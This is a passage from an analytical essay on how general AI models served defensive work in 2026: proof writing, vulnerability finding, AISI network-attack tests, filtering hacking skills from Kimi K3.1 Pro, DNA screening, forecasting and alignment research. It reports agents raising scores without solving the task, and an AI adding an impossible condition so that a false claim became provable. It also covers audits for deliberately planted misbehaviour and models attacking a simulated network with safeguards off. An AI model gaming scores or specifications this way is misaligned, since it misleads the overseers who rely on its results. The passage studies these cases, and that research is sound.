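The comparison with seL4 overstates the progress because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Claude's proofs mostly establish that programs don't crash, so a library that returned 7 for every sum could pass unless the original test also checked the answer. Claude's proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a fairly simple processor design.

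Most servers and desktop computers use the x86 design, which is harder to model. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have proved how one complete x86 program behaves under Linux, and believe theirs is the first published proof of this kind. They combined general-purpose AI models with expert human guidance, according to *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026).

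Work by Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, gives a fairer measure of the time saved. He verified the "borrow checker" of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects code that might use the same data in conflicting ways. The work took 27 working days with Claude's help, against an estimated five to six months without AI, which makes it four or five times as fast. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), the organisation behind another proof checker.

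By the autumn, people were doing less of the proving. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind verified the reference software for Signal, an encrypted messaging system. One of the proven properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. People guided an AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without supervision. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. The AlphaProof Code system shows that an organisation can package this work as a specialised tool.

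Claude has also written proofs outside security. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely alone for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, producing the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The same general skill seems to account for this result and the one in security.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann explained why proofs suit language models so well. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Few other applications on the lists have such an easy and reliable test of the AI's work.

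But a proof can pass the checker without proving the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, distinguish two ways this can happen. The mathematical model may not match the program, or the specification may not express what people want from the program.

In one benchmark, Claude had to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps the copies of its data in agreement. Claude gave roughly the textbook description of the general method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

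For a faulty specification, Tolmach and Klaus use a deliberately wrong piece of arithmetic. If 3^x = 5, then

3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45

Researchers asked an AI system to formally state the false claim that the answer to a problem involving 3^x = 5 is 51. The system added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study, the checker could read 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% of the agent's statements were faithful to the original.

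Anthropic's project avoided part of this problem by taking its properties from developers' existing tests and by reasoning about the compiled program instead of a model's description of it. That approach works only where good tests exist. It also does little about "logic bugs", in which software breaks an unwritten rule without crashing, as when an online shop accepts the same gift voucher twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of looking for such bugs with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. This is some evidence that elaborate specialised tools are unnecessary, at least when the underlying model is good.

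### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic also used Claude to search for flaws directly. By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later broke the HAWK signature scheme, had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed about 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or 91%, according to Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects*. The rate may be lower for the rest if reviewers started with the most convincing cases.

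The reviewers had dealt with only about 8% of the list. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI tested how well three OpenAI models, with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, could attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with no deliberately planted way in. The table combines the results with costs from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

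| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median cost per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts | $168 |

Real companies have some advantages over Zero Energy. The simulated network was smaller than a typical company's, nobody was defending it, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, progress in 2026 was very fast. AISI reported that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network from start to finish, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test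 in five hours*).

These models are general-purpose, and their skill at attacking seems to come largely from their general ability. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit flaws. The skill came from improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. AISI sees a wider trend of this kind, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

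Anthropic finds some reassurance in the history of fuzzers. When developers first used them on a large scale, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws. They did, but projects such as OSS-Fuzz later made them an important part of defence. The precedent is encouraging about the long run but is a weaker guide to the time in between. The comparison is also limited because a fuzzer can only find a crash, whereas the models in AISI's test carried out whole attacks.

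### Whether one model can have only the protective skill

If general progress improves attack and defence together, a developer might try to remove a model's dangerous skills. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this in October 2026 before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Nobody can recall such a model, and users can strip out its safeguards, but a skill it never learned should be harder to add.

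Moonshot noticed that its model kept getting better at exploiting flaws as training went on. Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything.

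| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The scores come from Moonshot's own test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the test. Further training had raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and removing the security material lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. The released model still succeeds four times out of five, though it fails twice as often as the unfiltered model would.

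The result makes sense if hacking mostly requires understanding software. A model that can follow a large program and work out why it fails has learned much of what an attacker needs, even without training on attacks. Moonshot could presumably lower the score further by removing more coding data, but the model would then be worse at programming. Maier gives no before-and-after score for finding and repairing flaws, so it isn't clear how much defensive skill the model lost.

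Moonshot defends the release on other grounds. It says it doesn't want open models to extend the limit of what attackers can do, and that K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot's argument is about timing, much like Bostrom's in 2002. But three months may be too short for defenders to fix the flaws that closed models found, judging by the backlog of unreviewed flaws in May.

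Filtering training data has worked better for dangerous knowledge than for dangerous skill. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small language models. The models did much worse on questions about the subject and about as well as before on unrelated ones, and extensive retraining on such text didn't easily restore the knowledge. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. Filtering can remove specialised facts because they appear in few places, but it is much less effective against programming ability, which a coding model learns from all of its training data.

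Even when a model's skills at attack and defense can't be separated, the products of those skills may be separable. A proof that a software library can't crash is useful to defenders and nearly useless to attackers, whichever model wrote it, while a list of unrepaired flaws helps whoever holds it. A developer could therefore keep a dangerous model to itself, use it to write proofs and patches, and publish only those. This would work as long as nobody else had a comparable model.

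### DNA screening and protein design

Screening DNA orders, the main biosecurity application on the lists, has needed only narrow tools so far. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), researchers led by a team at Microsoft used AI protein-design software to generate altered versions of harmful proteins on a computer. They found that DNA suppliers' screening programs would miss many of these versions.

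The researchers warned suppliers and software makers privately, worked with them on a patch, and published only after the patch was in use. On average the patched programs caught about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work. The team didn't make any of the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have worked. Some got through, so it is still worth checking who the customers are, as the Institute for Progress wants.

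In this study, the danger and the protection both came from specialised software. The protein design programs can't hold a conversation, and the screening programs only compare sequences. People did the rest of the work. The study is also a good small example of DTD, because the researchers shortened the protection gap by controlling when others learned of the problem.

Researchers have used both kinds of AI to design medicines. Bostrom's 2002 list included vaccines and antiviral drugs, and researchers now use AI to design antibodies, proteins that attach to a target such as a virus and can block it. In 2025, the company Chai Discovery reported testing at most 20 new antibody designs from a narrow system, Chai-2, against each of 52 targets. For half of the targets, at least one design attached. Earlier computer methods had usually required screening far more candidates.

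A general-purpose model can direct such tools. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues gave several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o different roles, such as immunologist and critic. The agents held meetings, chose existing protein software and wrote the code to connect it. They designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), two of which showed promising binding to recent variants of the covid-19 virus in laboratory tests. A human researcher set the goal and commented on the plans, and people did the laboratory work.

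Similarly, Claude designed new binding proteins by running open-source design and prediction models, with a budget of up to $10,000 of computing per target. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal general model then rewrote the code of more than 30 such narrow models in just under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. A project that spent its whole $10,000 budget on running these models would then need about $2,500 for the same work.

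The narrow models still predict which proteins will bind, and a general model makes them cheaper and easier to use. Anyone who downloads the code gets this speed-up, whatever they want to design. None of these results is a finished medicine. A protein that binds to a virus in the laboratory may fail in patients, and AI does little to shorten the wait to see whether volunteers get sick.

### Forecasting and group deliberation

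Forecasting tools have relied on general language models, because the questions range over almost everything in the news. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

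The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually tests language models against people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In October 2025, superforecasters led with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Ignoring the adjustment, this is like the difference between always giving the right outcome a 72% chance and always giving it 68%. The institute extrapolated the trend and expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

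GPT-4.5 is several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. Combining models can also improve forecasts. The British start-up Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in a summer 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its system divides a question into parts and gives them to language models from several companies. The ordinary software around the models is specific to forecasting, but general models supply the knowledge and most of the judgement.

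Scores of this kind mostly cover forecasts of events in the next few weeks or months. Forethought wants forecasts about new technologies and their strategic consequences, which may take decades to check and have few similar past cases. A good short-term record is encouraging, but people can't check the long-term forecasts until it is too late to use them.

Groups have used both statistical software and language models to help them deliberate. The best-known comparison of AI with people is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and studied it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom.

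Members of a small group first wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement that did best in a simulated vote. Members then criticised it, and the system revised it using the same process. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

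That is a modest lead, and the mediators were not professionals, so the study doesn't show that the system can match a skilled one. A statement that everyone likes may also be vague. But the system didn't need an especially capable model. The researchers adapted Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, and trained it for this task alone.

In early 2025, officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, ran a much larger exercise. Nearly 8,000 residents suggested ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them. They voted on Polis, a program that groups people by their voting patterns and long predates modern chatbots. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, sorted the ideas by topic and summarised where people agreed. Polis could have found the points of agreement without Gemini, but somebody would have had to read about 4,000 suggestions.

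### AI systems that do alignment research

Every notable case of automated alignment research so far has relied on general models. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic asked versions of Claude to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had secretly trained to behave badly in a particular way. A single agent identified the hidden cause in about 13% of attempts. The figure rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

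An agent that misses most planted faults can't give much assurance by finding nothing in a new model.

Anthropic reported a much stronger result in April 2026, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The problem was "weak-to-strong supervision": how to train a capable model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers scored each method by

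gap recovered = (result − weak teacher) / (best possible − weak teacher)

where "best possible" is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A score of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means that the weak teacher did no harm.

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. Together they used about 800 hours of research time and cost about $18,000.

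People still had a lot to check. Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the strong model to use that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers disqualified such results and also tested the best method elsewhere. It scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training a full-sized Claude model.

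This problem was unusually suitable for automation because it has a single score that a computer can calculate, which much alignment work lacks. If researchers can't define success, a system that is good at raising scores may produce many results that people have to examine one by one, as happened with the software flaws.

Nothing in the agents' method was specific to safety research, which supports Forethought's worry that automating either safety or capabilities research helps to automate the other.

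### Which applications have relied on general models

The results fall into three groups.

| Application | What narrow tools did | What general models did | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA screening | Designed the test cases and screened them | Nothing essential | Narrow tools serve |
| Software security | Checked proofs and found crashes | Wrote the proofs, found flaws and patched some | Relied on general models |
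| Forecasting | Gathered and combined estimates | Supplied knowledge and judgement | Relied on general models |
| Alignment research | Calculated scores | Proposed and ran the experiments | Relied on general models |
| Antibody and protein design | Designed proteins and predicted binding | Chose the tools and sped them up | Mixed |
| Group deliberation | Collected votes and grouped opinions | Drafted statements and summaries | Mixed |

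People may have used a general model without needing one. A team verified seL4 without any language model, so in software security the general model saved labour that people could in principle have done themselves. Researchers also tend to use whatever is at hand. Anthropic's staff already had Claude, while a model trained only to write proofs might have worked as well but taken a year to build. Finding out would require giving both kinds of system the same task and budget, which none of these projects did.

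The opposite mistake is also possible, because general AI may have contributed to a narrow tool in ways that aren't visible in the finished product, as it did with the protein models whose code Claude rewrote.

The applications also differ in how capable a general model they need. The Habermas Machine ran on a model from 2022 and the nanobody project on one from 2024, so neither required further progress. Software verification needed more capable models. Not long ago the best AI systems could verify only simple programs, such as a single loop, and the work on OSS-Fuzz and Signal came after general models had improved a great deal. The same improvements took OpenAI's models from failing every attempt on Zero Energy to succeeding every time.
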